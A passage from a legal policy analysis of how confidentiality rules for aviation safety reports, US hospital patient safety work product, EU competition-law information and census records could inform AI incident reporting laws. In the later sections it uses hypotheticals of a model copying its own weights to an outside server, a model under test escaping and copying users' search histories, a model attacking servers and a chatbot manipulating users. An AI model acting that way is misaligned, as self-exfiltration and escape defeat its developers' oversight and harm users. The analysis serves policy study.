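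According to Holland & Knight's *Court Holds Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) Materials Not Protected by Privilege* (2008), the judge reasoned that the FAA's secrecy regulations restricted disclosure by the FAA but gave the airline no privilege in a lawsuit. Courts in Colorado and New York had reached the same conclusion. The judge declined to follow the Cali decision, which predated the regulations. The families would receive the reports under a confidentiality order, so the ruling did not make the reports public.

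Claims Journal (2008) reported that the FAA, Southwest Airlines and a pilots' union had all filed briefs against disclosure. The Regional Airline Association said the ruling threatened the integrity of the whole program, according to the aviation news service AIN (2008). This fear was reasonable, because employees who agreed to help the airline improve safety had not agreed to supply evidence against it. But employees kept reporting, and airlines now forward more than 100,000 reports a year to NASA, even though Congress has never given ASAP material a general privilege in civil lawsuits.

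Keeping reports out of court can also leave important facts about a crash undiscovered. Rapoport and Teich point out in *The Erosion of Secrecy in Air Disaster Litigation* that such facts often first emerge when the victims' lawyers demand documents. Rapoport and Teich represent crash victims, so they have an interest in disclosure, but a public investigation may well miss something that a determined opponent would find.

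These cases show that a court's access to safety reports depends heavily on who holds them. A court can order an airline to produce reports it has kept, regardless of what the FAA has promised the airline's employees, but it can't order NASA to produce originals that NASA has destroyed.

### The 2025 collision near Washington

On 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided as the jet approached Reagan National Airport, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. In March, the NTSB reported that between October 2021 and December 2024, airliners and helicopters near the airport had come within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other 15,214 times, or about 13 times a day. In 85 of those cases, they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically.

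The NTSB also examined voluntary safety reports and FAA data from 2011 to 2024. It found that at least once a month, a helicopter had come close enough to trigger an airliner's collision alarm, which tells the pilots to climb or descend. Journalists who searched NASA's public database after the crash found pilots' accounts of earlier encounters with helicopters near the airport.

The FAA therefore had access to much of the information. In January 2026, the NTSB concluded that the FAA had placed a helicopter route too close to a runway's approach path. The FAA had then failed to regularly review its helicopter routes and the available data, and had not acted on recommendations to reduce the risk of a collision. It restricted helicopter traffic near the airport only after the crash.

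The legal protections don't explain this failure. The firewall would have stopped the FAA from punishing a pilot who reported a near miss, but the FAA could still have moved the route. The count of 15,214 encounters came from records of aircraft positions, which don't depend on anyone choosing to report. Secrecy may still have reduced the pressure on the FAA, because outsiders could read some individual accounts but couldn't easily see how often such encounters happened.

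An AI law could address this problem by requiring the receiving agency to answer each serious warning within a fixed time and to publish the number still unanswered. This would put pressure on the agency without revealing which developer had filed a report.

### How much could AI copy?

NASA's system has become a common model for AI proposals. In *Message Incoming*, Croxton, Robusto and colleagues (2024) ask Congress to create a voluntary AI incident hub, probably at the National Institute of Standards and Technology. They chose the institute partly because, like NASA, it has no enforcement role. The hub would cost an estimated $10 million to $25 million a year, compared with about $3 million for NASA's contract to process aviation reports.

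Contributors could reveal their identity only to the hub's staff. But Croxton and colleagues also suggest that staff might share incidents with the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, while taking unspecified steps to minimize retribution. That would weaken the protection they want to copy, since pilots trust NASA largely because it does not give the FAA names it could use to pursue them.

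Aviation safety reports often remain useful without names. In the 1970s, two pilots told NASA that controllers near Las Vegas had directed them to fly at 3,500 feet toward high ground, when the minimum safe altitude was 4,800 feet. The FAA could change its procedures without knowing who the pilots were. The details that make an AI safety report useful usually identify the developer, and even California's anonymized totals might reveal which developer was involved.

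The exceptions would also matter more in AI than in aviation. Three of California's four types of critical safety incident require actual harm, which makes them more like aviation accidents than near misses. NASA would pass on reports of such accidents with the reporter's name attached. It would do the same with reports of crimes, and prosecutors might argue that a case like the Hugging Face breach was a crime. Copying aviation's exceptions would therefore remove protection from many of the incidents that developers must report.

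The aviation model fits individual employees at AI companies better than it fits the companies themselves. Thousands of engineers could report near misses to an independent body, which could hide their identities even when readers could guess the company. The engineers would need protection from their employers as well as from the government. NASA (2021) says its system is not for whistleblowing or enforcement, so a channel that followed its example would have to be separate from whistleblowing. It would also need independent experts. NASA doesn't let its analysts hold continuing jobs with the FAA or airlines, but it can recruit retired pilots and controllers, whereas AI has few retired specialists in frontier models.

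For reports by companies, a closer precedent is the FAA's *Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program* (2024), under which airlines and other regulated businesses disclose their own apparent violations. The FAA generally forgoes a civil penalty if the company comes forward before the agency finds out, stops the violation and carries out an acceptable fix. This safe harbor doesn't depend on hiding the company's identity from the FAA, so it would work even in an industry with three companies.

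However, the FAA doesn't offer this treatment to those already required to report failures, malfunctions and defects, and the main AI laws make incident reports compulsory. Legislators could still adapt the idea by offering leniency only to developers that disclose more than the law demands, such as near misses or a full account of the cause. A developer that filed the minimum on time would avoid a penalty for failing to report, but would get no further protection.

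## Hospital safety reports in the United States

Congress gave hospitals a general privilege for their employees' safety reports, something it never gave airlines. Under the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, a hospital can send accounts of its mistakes to outside experts, and regulators and injured patients normally cannot obtain those accounts. The protection is weakest when another law requires the hospital to keep the same information. Courts have disagreed since 2014 about how much of a document loses its protection in that case.

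The act followed a 1999 report by the Institute of Medicine, which estimated that medical errors killed up to 98,000 Americans a year, mostly because of faulty systems rather than reckless individuals. Justice Scott (2014) recounted in *Tibbs v. Bunnell*, a Kentucky case, that malpractice suits dealt only with negligence that caused harm, and that no process existed for near misses. Hospitals also had little reason to tell one another about their errors, since anything they wrote down might be used in a lawsuit.

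### How the act works

Hospitals participate voluntarily, by signing a contract with a patient safety organization that the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) has certified and listed. Insurers and regulators can't serve as patient safety organizations. The hospital collects information about errors in an internal "patient safety evaluation system" and sends it to the organization, which compares it with reports from other hospitals and suggests improvements.

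The organization may also contribute to a national database of errors. A contractor first removes anything that identifies the hospital, and HHS agencies can't see the originals. The government usually doesn't receive identified medical reports at all, whereas in aviation a government agency receives identified reports and then destroys them.

The protected material is called "patient safety work product." Under the U.S. Code's *§ 299b–22* and the definitions that precede it, the term covers three kinds of information:

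- material that a hospital prepares for a patient safety organization and sends to it, if it could improve care;
- material that the organization develops itself for its safety work;
- material that reveals the deliberations or analysis of the hospital's evaluation system, or the fact that the hospital reported something through it.

It doesn't cover medical records, bills or other original records, or information that the hospital collects or keeps separately from the evaluation system.

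Work product is both privileged and confidential. The privilege keeps it out of subpoenas, discovery, public-records requests and evidence, including in disciplinary cases against doctors. Officials can't admit it as evidence in a rulemaking proceeding, whereas the cybersecurity laws of 2015 and 2022 let reports inform new security rules. Anyone who holds the material must keep it confidential, and this duty generally still applies after a permitted disclosure. A person who knowingly or recklessly discloses identifiable material faces a civil penalty of up to $10,000 per violation.

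The exceptions for crime are narrower than those in aviation. A court may admit work product in a criminal case only after a judge examines it privately and finds that it contains evidence of a crime, matters to the case and isn't reasonably available elsewhere. Someone who reasonably believes that the police need the material may give it to them without that finding. The police could then use it as a lead, but prosecutors would still need the judge's approval to use it in court.

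Hospitals may also share work product with researchers, their accreditors and the Food and Drug Administration (for products the agency regulates). They may disclose the work product more widely if every provider it identifies agrees.

Employees get less protection than their hospitals. A hospital can't punish a nurse for reporting an error in good faith, and the nurse can sue for reinstatement if it does. But HHS's 2008 rule lets a hospital use patient safety work product internally for any purpose, including discipline, so it could still discipline the nurse based on her own account of a mistake.

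### How one document can gain or lose protection

Suppose a patient dies during surgery and a nurse writes a page about what she saw. Whether the page is work product depends on why she wrote it and where the hospital keeps it. The answers below follow HHS's guidance document *Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005* (2016).

| What the nurse and the hospital do | Does the act protect the page? |
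|---|---|
| She writes it for the staff who handle legal claims | No |
| She writes it solely for the patient safety organization, which receives it | Yes |
| She writes it for the organization, but the hospital removes it from the evaluation system before sending it and records the removal | No longer |
| State law requires the page, and the hospital keeps it only in the evaluation system | No |
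| State law requires the page, and the hospital keeps the original elsewhere and a copy in the system | The copy, but not the original |
| The hospital then loses the original while it still has a duty to keep it | No, the copy loses its protection too |

The nurse can testify about what she saw in every case, because the act doesn't make the underlying facts secret.

### The Kentucky cases

*Tibbs* arose after Luvetta Goff died from complications of elective spine surgery at the University of Kentucky Hospital. A surgical nurse reported the event that day through the hospital's evaluation system, which automatically sent every incident report to the hospital's patient safety organization within 45 days. Goff's family sued the surgeons and asked for the report, which the surgeons argued was privileged.

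Kentucky requires hospitals to keep incident investigation reports, and this hospital had created none outside its protected system. Scott concluded that the hospital couldn't make required information privileged by entering it only in that system. A trial judge should therefore read the report privately, release what a state-required report would normally contain, and withhold anything else that was privileged. The two dissenting justices agreed that the family was entitled to the required information, but thought the hospital should supply it from its ordinary records. They feared that hospitals would stop participating in the system if judges could search their safety files. Only three of the six justices who heard the case fully supported Scott's reasoning, so it did not bind later courts.

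In May 2016, HHS largely adopted the same view in its guidance, which described two ways some hospitals appeared to misuse the act. Some kept required records only in the evaluation system and refused to release them. Others made a proper record, copied it into the system, destroyed the original and claimed that the copy was privileged. HHS had previously treated such a copy as protected even when the original was unavailable, and it acknowledged the change. Medical Economics reported that groups representing healthcare providers disagreed about how to interpret the guidance.

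The Kentucky Supreme Court used the guidance four months later. Eva Louise Nall had died after laparoscopic surgery, and her husband wanted every report about her care. A trial judge had decided that the act protected only documents created solely to inform a patient safety organization. Justice Keller (2016), in *Baptist Health Richmond, Inc. v. Clouse*, sought a middle ground between the opinions in *Tibbs*. If a hospital can prove it met its state reporting and record-keeping duties, a judge has no reason to review the files in its evaluation system. If it can't, the judge may examine them and release the information that state-required reports usually contain. The patient's side then has to show what that information is.

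This gives hospitals a good reason to keep the required records, because judges then do not review the rest of their records. In a later case about a fall at a hospital, the Kentucky Supreme Court held that the hospital's root cause analysis was protected as work product, according to Jackson Kelly's *Kentucky Supreme Court Peer Review Privilege Decision re Hospital Root Cause Analysis*.

### The Florida cases

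The conflict is sharper in Florida, where voters amended the state constitution in 2004 to give patients access to records of any "adverse medical incident," including incidents involving other patients. More than 80 percent of voters approved the measure, known as Amendment 7.

Marie Charles suffered a severe neurological injury that her family blamed on a Jacksonville hospital. Her brother asked for three years of incident records. The hospital handed over the reports it had to file with the state and two internal reports about Charles, but it withheld other internal "occurrence reports" as work product.

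The Florida Supreme Court ruled against the hospital in January 2017 in *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital of Florida, Inc.* Justice Pariente (2017) reasoned that such reports had never been work product, because Florida law required hospitals to create and keep them and gave patients a right to see them. A hospital could not override that right by joining a voluntary federal program. The parties had tried to drop the case the day before oral argument, but the court refused because the issue mattered throughout the state. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the hospital's appeal that October, according to Baker Donelson's *Peer Review Not Protected*.

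*Charles* protects less material than the Kentucky cases do. A Kentucky judge separates the required facts from the rest of a document, while the Florida court treated the whole category of reports as unprotected. Under that court's reasoning, a state can also reduce the federal privilege by requiring hospitals to keep more records and giving patients access to them.

Nearly six years later, a Florida appeals court found limits to *Charles* in *Tallahassee Memorial Healthcare, Inc. v. Wiles* (Nordby, 2022). A hospital employee had written a safety report twelve days after a baby had trouble breathing at birth. Doctors eventually diagnosed cerebral palsy, and the parents sued. The court held that the report was privileged because the hospital had sent it to a patient safety organization and state law hadn't required it. The event hadn't qualified as a reportable "adverse incident" because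 nobody had diagnosed a listed brain or spinal injury when the employee wrote the report. The court also held that federal law overrode Amendment 7 for this report. It referred both questions to the Florida Supreme Court, and the parents asked that court to reverse the decision.

The same appeals court then extended the privilege to a report about a visitor who slipped and fell, according to Bloomberg Law's *Florida Hospital’s Slip & Fall Report Protected From Discovery* (2023).

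The most important recent ruling came from a federal appeals court in a discrimination suit against BayCare, a Florida hospital group. Tara Loux, a surgeon, sued after BayCare fired her over surgical errors. She wanted its files on doctors who had also made errors but kept their jobs. The trial judge ordered BayCare to produce the files because it had used them for internal reviews as well as for reporting to a patient safety organization.

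Judge Brasher rejected that test in *In re BayCare Medical Group, Inc.* (2024). The act doesn't require a document to have a sole purpose, and HHS's suggestion that it might came from guidance, which isn't law. BayCare had also avoided the mistake in *Tibbs* by writing its reports to Florida separately, through the state's own portal, and never using the disputed files to meet a state duty. Brasher distinguished *Charles* because Loux had no state right to see the files. Bloomberg Law's *Florida Doctor Denied Access to Hospital's Patient Safety Data* (2024) reported that the trial judge reviewed the files again and found them privileged.

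After *BayCare*, it is much less risky for a hospital to use an analysis for a second internal purpose than to use it to meet a state's reporting requirements. The safest practice is to write two documents, one with the facts the state requires and another with the analysis.

### Has care become safer?

HHS's inspector general (HHS OIG) found in 2019 that more than half of acute care hospitals worked with a patient safety organization and that nearly all of those hospitals valued the relationship. The program has been much less successful at supporting learning nationwide. According to HHS OIG's *The Patient Safety Organization Program* (2025), HHS listed 108 organizations in 2023, but only 3 to 13 contributed to the national database each year between 2010 and 2022.

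HHS OIG found that doubts about the legal protections made some hospitals reluctant to share data for national use, and recommended that HHS clarify how others may use the data submitted to the database. This finding rests on a small number of interviews, including some with four hospitals and five patient safety organizations. In its 2019 review, HHS OIG also found that 31 of 74 organizations couldn't contribute because they didn't use the required data format.

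Duplicate reporting also takes up staff time. Medicare, the federal insurance program for older people, adjusts its payments to hospitals using data they report on patient falls. One patient safety organization told the inspector general that these data were of little use for preventing falls, so hospitals had to collect different data for the organization.

The inspector general found that 27 percent of hospitalized Medicare patients suffered harm in 2008, the year patient safety organizations began operating, and 25 percent in 2018. These figures make a large national improvement unlikely, but they can't isolate the act's effect because they don't compare participating hospitals with others. Studies of individual organizations have found improvements at their member hospitals.

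Privilege can't help with errors that a hospital doesn't notice or examine. In the 2018 sample, hospitals' own systems missed 49 percent of harm events. They captured 94 events, and the inspector general had enough information to assess the response to 48. Hospitals had investigated 17 of those 48, and 11 of the investigations led to changes, according to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*.

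The same sample suggests that mandatory reporting covers few of the events that hospitals could study. Maxwell's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* found that hospitals had to report only 15 of the 94 captured events to outside authorities. But state duties to keep internal records, like the one in *Tibbs*, can cover many more events.

### Does the privilege hide negligence?

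Lawyers for patients worry that a hospital can hide its most damaging account of an error from patients. In its brief in *Wiles v. Tallahassee Memorial Healthcare, Inc.* (2023), the American Association for Justice, an association of trial lawyers, asks whether sending a report to a patient safety organization can make it privileged when state law already required the hospital to keep it. HHS's two examples of misuse show that the worry is reasonable.

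Supporters of the privilege reply that patients can still get all the evidence they could get before 2005. Senator Ted Kennedy told the Senate that original records, such as patients' charts, would remain accessible. Patients can also question the nurse and the surgeons under oath. Without the privilege, many of the analyses might never exist. The American Medical Association has argued that exposing them in lawsuits could stifle the sharing of information (AMA's *Confidential patient safety information threatened in Florida court case*).

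The reply is most convincing when a patient wants to prove what happened in one operation, and less so when the question is whether the hospital had ignored earlier warnings. Charles could read her own chart, but the withheld reports concerned other patients, whose charts she couldn't see. She could ask managers about earlier incidents, but she would have to know which ones to ask about.

### One AI incident under several laws

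An AI developer could face a harder version of the same problem. Suppose a model copies its own weights to an outside server, and the engineers write a frank ten-page analysis. If Congress enacted H.R. 9477, which is still a bill, nobody could obtain the federal report through discovery or use it as evidence against the developer. California and New York require only four items, so the developer can write half a page for each and keep the analysis separate, as BayCare did.

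The EU's Code of Practice makes that separation impossible because it requires the final report to include a root cause analysis and describe related near misses. Most of the ten pages would also fulfill a duty that carries no such privilege. If an American court followed *Tibbs*, a plaintiff could argue that the developer had to hand over whatever the EU report required. The developer could answer that the hospital cases concerned duties under American law, but that answer would fail if New York's AI office used its rulemaking power to require the same analysis.

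The privilege in H.R. 9477 could also be narrower than the one in the hospital law. Brasher refused to add a sole-purpose test to the 2005 act, but the bill contains one for drafts and other preparatory material. Engineers who prepared a single draft for both U.S. and EU authorities could lose the privilege for it.

Writing separate reports reduces this risk, but the reports may be inconsistent. A developer with 72 hours to report may give New York one estimate of when the model escaped and give the Commerce Department a different one a few days later. An attorney general might treat the difference as evidence of a false statement, even if the estimate changed only because the engineers had learned more.

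Congress could protect the same information wherever a developer files it. That would stop New York from using its copy, but it would also override any state law that gave victims access. More narrowly, Congress could protect only the developer's analysis, even if a state also required it, and keep the facts available, including the date, the model, the harm and the original logs. States could then ask for more detail without weakening the federal privilege, and people harmed by a model would still have the original records. Congress could also adopt the rule in *Clouse* and let a judge open the protected analysis only if the developer failed to prove that it had supplied the facts. Neither approach would bind the European Commission, which could still use its own copy to impose a fine.

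## European competition law

The European Commission has followed a use limitation in its competition cases since 1962. The current version, Article 28 of Regulation 1/2003, lets officials use the information they collect "only for the purpose for which it was acquired." The rule covers answers to formal questions, interviews, documents copied during unannounced inspections and data from inquiries into whole industries. Companies have litigated it for decades, and the resulting rulings are the best guide to how European judges would treat a similar clause for AI safety reports. Judges have been fairly strict about the use of information as evidence in another matter, but have mostly let officials use it as a lead.

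### What inspectors find by chance

In October 1983, Commission officials inspected several companies they suspected of running a cartel in polypropylene, a plastic. What they learned made them suspect cartels in two other plastics, PVC and polyethylene, and in January 1987 they inspected Dow's Dutch subsidiary. Dow complained that the Commission had collected the earlier information for one purpose and used it for another.

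The Court of Justice ruled against Dow in *Dow Benelux NV v Commission of the European Communities* (1989). It agreed that the Commission may not use evidence from an inspection in a matter unrelated to that inspection's subject, but held that the Commission may open a new inquiry to check or complete information it "happened to obtain." The Court thought that banning this would go further than companies' defense rights require and would hinder the Commission in finding infringements.

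The Commission may therefore make derivative use of what it finds. It only has to collect the evidence again under a new decision that states the new purpose, whereas a prosecutor under *Kastigar* needs an independent source.

The Commission can even collect the same documents again. In the PVC case, it followed its 1983 inspections with further visits and requests for information. The Court of Justice accepted in a 2002 judgment, reproduced by the legal publisher Sdu, that the Commission could ask for fresh copies of documents it already held from the first inquiry and use the copies as evidence. Otherwise, a company under inspection could make every document about its other cartels unusable by handing them all over. On this reasoning, an AI developer could not make its server logs unusable by attaching them to an incident report.

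### What national authorities may remember

The Commission shares much of its competition information with national authorities. In the late 1980s, several Spanish banks and their trade association answered questions from the Commission. They also notified it of their agreements on Form A/B, hoping for clearance or an exemption. Spain's competition authority then accused them of restricting competition in bank services and commissions. The banks said the information they had given the Commission was the real reason for the case.

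In *Dirección General de Defensa de la Competencia v Asociación Española de Banca* (1992), usually called *Spanish Banks*, the Court of Justice barred national authorities from using the answers or the notifications as evidence. The authorities could still consider the information when deciding whether to open a case, because the Court did not require them to suffer "acute amnesia." They could then prove the facts with evidence gathered under national law.

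This rule is stricter than *Dow Benelux* in one respect. The Commission could base its inspection of Dow on what it had learned earlier, but a national authority had to keep the information internal and couldn't rely on it even in a preliminary investigation. That seems to rule out citing a bank's notification in an application for a search warrant. An official who had learned from the notification where to search would need other grounds to justify the search.

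The notifications are most relevant to AI. The regulation then in force limited how answers to the Commission's questions could be used. It had no such rule for notifications, but the Court of Justice protected them too. The court reasoned that the duty of professional secrecy in the EU's founding treaty bars officials from disclosing information and, unless a law expressly allows it, from using it for any purpose other than the one for which they obtained it. It added that companies took a risk by notifying an agreement and received some immunity from fines in return, which would be worth much less if national authorities could use the notification to punish them.

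Since 2004, Article 12 of Regulation 1/2003 has loosened the evidence rule by letting the Commission and national competition authorities exchange confidential information and use it as evidence. They may use it only to apply EU competition law, and only on the subject for which the sending authority collected it. An authority that also applies national competition law in the same case may use the information for that too if national law leads to the same outcome. According to GVH's *Exchange of information*, a page from Hungary's competition authority, authorities may use the information to penalize individuals only if the sending authority's own law provides for similar penalties or the sending authority respected the individual's defense rights as fully as the receiving country would. In the second case, the receiving country may not use the information to imprison anyone.

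### A government that is also a competitor

Limits on using a company's documents as evidence give it little protection if the authority reading them also has a commercial interest in them. The Court of Justice considered this problem in 1994, after the Commission ordered SEP, a Dutch electricity company, to hand over its contract to buy gas from Norway's Statoil. The Commission would normally have passed the contract to the Dutch authorities, but the Dutch state part-owned Gasunie, which competed with Statoil to supply SEP.

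In a judgment available on the legal database Lexploria, the judges acknowledged that a use limitation can't require officials to ignore what they have read. So when a company objects to a national authority seeing a document, the Commission has to decide on the objection, give reasons, and let the company challenge the decision before it sends anything.

SEP's problem resembles that of a developer whose safety report might reach a ministry that buys its models. A ban on using the report in contract negotiations would be nearly impossible to enforce, because nobody can tell what influenced a negotiator. A right to object before the ministry receives the report is more practical, but neither the AI Act nor any of the three state laws gives developers that right.

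### A briefing before the raid

In March 2011, the Commission inspected Deutsche Bahn, the German rail company, on suspicion of giving its subsidiaries preferential rebates on electricity for trains. According to Steptoe's *The fine line between fortuitous discovery and fishing expedition*, the Commission also briefed the inspectors on an unrelated complaint against the company, which concerned DUSS, a subsidiary that managed some of the group's infrastructure. The inspectors found documents about DUSS, and the Commission ordered two more inspections to follow them up.

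The Commission said it had mentioned the complaint only as background information. Advocate General Wahl, who advised the Court of Justice on the case, didn't believe this. He suspected the Commission wanted its staff to "keep their eyes peeled" for evidence about DUSS, as quoted in Wolters Kluwer's *European Commission dawn raids*.

In *Deutsche Bahn AG and Others v Commission* (2015), the Court of Justice annulled the second and third inspection decisions because inspectors had violated the company's defense rights in gathering the information behind them (Competition Intelligence's *Court of Justice rules in Deutsche Bahn* (2015)). The first inspection stood. According to MLGTS, a Portuguese law firm, the court also kept the rule from *Dow Benelux* that the Commission may follow up on what it finds by chance.

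Derivative use is lawful if officials discovered the information by accident and unlawful if they arranged the discovery. This distinction makes sense for inspections, where officials choose what to open. It is harder to apply to an incident report, because the developer decides what goes into it and officials don't search for anything. It fits follow-up questions better. If the AI Office slipped questions supplied by the competition department into a request about a safety incident, the developer could cite *Deutsche Bahn* against any case built on the answers.

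It would first have to find out about the list. Deutsche Bahn was greatly helped because the Commission admitted briefing its inspectors and disputed only the reason, but an informal conversation between two officials leaves no such record.

Chance discoveries may also become more common. In July 2025, the European Commission's *EU antitrust procedural rules (revision)* (2025) set out options for updating Regulation 1/2003. Inspectors could access all business records wherever a company stores them, and the Commission could summon people for questioning and order companies to preserve data. None of the options would change Article 28, though one would extend the exchange of information to stricter national laws on the conduct of single companies. The Commission planned to publish its proposal in the third quarter of 2026, according to MLex's *EU antitrust review to be published by European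 Commission in Q3 2026* (2025).

### Confessions and the customers who want them

Competition authorities also depend on voluntary reports. Because cartels are secret, authorities offer leniency to members that confess. The first to confess usually escapes a fine, and later ones may get a reduction. But leniency doesn't stop the cartel's customers from suing for the money they overpaid. A company might escape a €50 million fine by confessing and then face €80 million in claims, in which the plaintiffs' best evidence is its confession.

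Article 28 mainly restricts public authorities, so it doesn't settle whether those customers may read the confession. In *Postbank* (BAILII, 1996), the EU's lower court held that the Commission has no duty to prohibit the use of its documents in national courts.

The dispute reached the Court of Justice through Pfleiderer, a German company that had bought more than €60 million worth of decorative paper from members of a cartel. Germany's competition authority fined the cartel in 2008, and Pfleiderer asked for the whole file, including the leniency applications. In *Pfleiderer* (2011), the court held that EU law neither guaranteed access nor forbade it. National courts had to decide case by case, weighing the customer's right to compensation against the usefulness of leniency.

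The results were hard to predict. The German court that had asked for the ruling refused Pfleiderer access to the leniency documents. In a different cartel case a few months later, an English judge read the disputed material himself and ordered the companies to disclose selected passages.

Austrian law let outsiders see a cartel file only if every party to the case agreed, and cartel members tended to refuse. In *Donau Chemie* (2013), the Court of Justice held that EU law did not allow this rule, because it prevented judges from weighing the interests for and against disclosure. An authority could not keep a whole file closed because of a general fear that disclosure would discourage confessions. It needed a reason specific to each document it withheld.

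Leaving judges to weigh disclosure case by case gave a company almost no protection when it was deciding whether to confess, since it would learn the outcome only years later. The EU's legislators removed this uncertainty in November 2014 with Directive 2014/104 on damages claims. Under the directive, national courts may never order anyone to disclose a leniency statement in such a claim. A judge may examine a document to confirm that it is a leniency statement, but if it is, the judge has no discretion to order its disclosure.

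The protection is absolute, but it covers only the account a company writes for the authority and similar statements made to settle a case. Emails, price lists and other documents that exist regardless of the investigation remain available to plaintiffs, even if the company attached them to its account. Other documents that a company or an authority prepares for the investigation become available once it ends. Because the directive protects one defined type of document, its limits are easier to identify than those hospitals face. As the Kentucky cases showed, hospitals have to work out for themselves which parts of a file are analysis and which are required facts.

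Courts and legislators have each strengthened confidentiality in some cases and weakened it in others. In *Spanish Banks*, judges created a protection that legislators had left out, and legislators then relaxed it through Article 12. The judges were more willing to restrain officials than cartel victims, who had their own right to compensation under EU law. An AI developer should expect courts to make the same distinction. If a model attacked a company's servers and the company asked a national court for the developer's incident report, the 2014 directive wouldn't apply, and the court would probably weigh the interests for and against disclosure, as in *Pfleiderer*. Only legislation could give the developer a definite answer, and for cartels, that legislation took more than three years.

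Competition authorities have also restricted derivative use among themselves. Under the Commission's 2004 notice on cooperation, authorities tell one another about new cases, but if a case began with a leniency application, the others may not use that information to start their own investigation. They may still investigate if they learn of the cartel from another source. This restriction comes close to the "acute amnesia" that the judges declined to require in *Spanish Banks*. The authorities accepted it because companies would be slower to confess to one authority if doing so could lead to cases in several other countries.

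### The Commission's other digital laws

The Commission also enforces the Digital Markets Act, which regulates very large online platforms, known as gatekeepers. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission released third annual report* (2026), there were seven gatekeepers in May 2026. They included Alphabet, Amazon and Meta, all of which also develop AI models. OpenAI and Anthropic were not among them.

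Unlike the AI Act, the Digital Markets Act has a clause, in Article 36, that lets the Commission use the information it collects only for the purposes of the Digital Markets Act, with two exceptions. According to the text reproduced by Better Regulation, officials may also use gatekeepers' information about planned acquisitions to apply EU and national merger rules, and their information about consumer profiling to apply data protection law.

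| Law | Permitted use of the information | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation 1/2003, Article 28 | The purpose for which officials acquired it | Exchange with national competition authorities; cooperation with national courts |
| Merger Regulation, Article 17 | The particular request, investigation or hearing | None in the same sentence |
| Digital Markets Act, Article 36 | The purposes of the act | Merger control; data protection |
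| AI Act, Article 78 | No express list | Not applicable, though officials must request only what they strictly need and delete it later |

The merger rule, quoted here from Better Regulation's *Article 17 Professional secrecy* (2004), is the strictest of the four. The Digital Markets Act is less strict than either of the older laws because it lets the Commission use information from one investigation of a gatekeeper in another under the same act.

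The Commission could argue that legislators deliberately left a purpose clause out of the AI Act in 2024, since they had written one for digital platforms in 2022. The developer could cite *Spanish Banks*, where the judges rejected much the same argument about notifications. The treaty's duty of secrecy still binds the Commission, and nothing in Article 78 expressly allows officials to use a safety report as evidence under another digital law. These points make the developer's case considerably stronger than the deletion duty alone would. The case is strongest for answers to formal requests, because those requests must state their purpose, and weakest for documents that a developer hands over informally. The Court of Justice has not decided the question for the AI Act.

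Suppose Company A, a gatekeeper, reports to the AI Office that a model under test escaped and copied users' search histories. The company also mentions in the report a permanent connection between its search engine and its AI laboratory. The Digital Markets Act restricts gatekeepers from combining personal data from different services without consent. Fines for violations can reach 10 percent of worldwide turnover, compared with 3 percent under the AI Act.

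The officials enforcing the Digital Markets Act probably couldn't quote the report in a case against Company A, but they could probably open their own inquiry because of it and demand records of the connection. *Dow Benelux* allowed a new inquiry under the same competition rules, and *Spanish Banks* allowed one under a different country's law, so allowing one under a different EU law would need only a small extension of those rulings. Company A would then face the larger fine because it had described its safety incident fully.

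Separate staff would reduce this risk, but the Commission is organized to work across these laws. Henna Virkkunen, who oversees the AI Act, shares responsibility for the Digital Markets Act with the competition commissioner, according to a 2026 European Commission report. Some of the work also overlaps. In April 2026, the Commission proposed that Google share search data with rivals, including providers of AI chatbots with search functions, The Brussels Times reported in *EU pushes Google to share search data access under new digital rules*.

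On 11 November 2026, the Commission proposed giving itself the power to investigate unfair online practices directly and impose fines of up to 6 percent of worldwide turnover (Xinhua's *EU proposes stronger online consumer protections, direct fining powers* (2026)). At present it can only coordinate national authorities in such cases. If the proposal becomes law, a report that a chatbot had manipulated its users could also interest the Commission's consumer officials. This would affect OpenAI and Anthropic as much as the gatekeepers.

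Legislators could settle when officials may use safety reports as evidence by adding a sentence to Article 78, modeled on the Digital Markets Act, that lists any other laws under which such use is allowed. The Commission could still follow leads from the reports. To prevent this, legislators could copy the promise that competition authorities make about leniency applications and forbid officials to open a case under another law because of an incident report.

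## Census and tax records in the United States

The European rulings mostly concern a regulator that wants to enforce one law with information it collected under another. American census and tax records have come under heavier pressure, from the military during the Second World War and from immigration authorities since 2025. Congress allows officials to use census answers only for statistics, and it lets other agencies see tax records only for reasons listed in law. Officials who break either rule can go to prison for up to five years. These limits are stronger than those in any AI law now in force, but officials have found several ways around them.

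Both laws also cover companies, but when the limits failed, most of those harmed were individuals with little money or political influence. An AI developer has lawyers and lobbyists, and only a few reports to keep track of. But it may want to sell its models to the government, which could make it reluctant to sue. The misuse would probably differ too, because officials searched census and tax records for thousands of people at once, while an official with a grudge against a developer would need only one report.

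### How the census limit developed

The main limit on the use of census answers is in section 9 of Title 13 of the U.S. Code. Officials of the Commerce Department, which includes the Census Bureau, may use the answers only for "the statistical purposes" for which people supplied them. They may not publish anything that identifies a person or business, or let anyone but the department's sworn staff examine individual reports. Section 8 lets the department supply statistical tables to others, but nobody may use information furnished under that section "to the detriment" of the people it relates to, except to prosecute violations of the census law.

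These rules began as a protection for businesses, as Anderson and Seltzer (2009) recount in *Federal Statistical Confidentiality and Business Data*. In the early 1900s, the Secretary of Commerce and Labor ordered the Census Bureau to show manufacturers' answers to officials investigating large corporations. The bureau's director refused, and the cabinet sided with him, according to a statistician's later recollection. In 1909, Congress restricted manufacturers' answers to statistical use.

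Individuals had only a proclamation by President William Howard Taft that answering the 1910 census could not harm anyone. During the First World War, officials used those answers to find and prosecute men who had failed to register for the draft, arguing that the proclamation did not have the force of law. In the 1920s, the bureau regularly told tax collectors the ages of children to help them enforce a tax on businesses that used child labor. Congress extended the statutory limit to individuals in 1929.

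### The wartime suspension

The FBI and military intelligence began asking for access to individual census answers in 1939. The FBI's director, J. Edgar Hoover, complained that the Census Bureau had repeatedly refused to help with investigations, and the Justice Department drafted a bill to override it. *Discussion*, a 2006 comment by Anderson and Seltzer on the Census Bureau's wartime role, describes how Census Director William Lane Austin led the opposition. The administration dropped the bill in early 1940 because it feared a poor response to that year's census and trouble in the presidential election.

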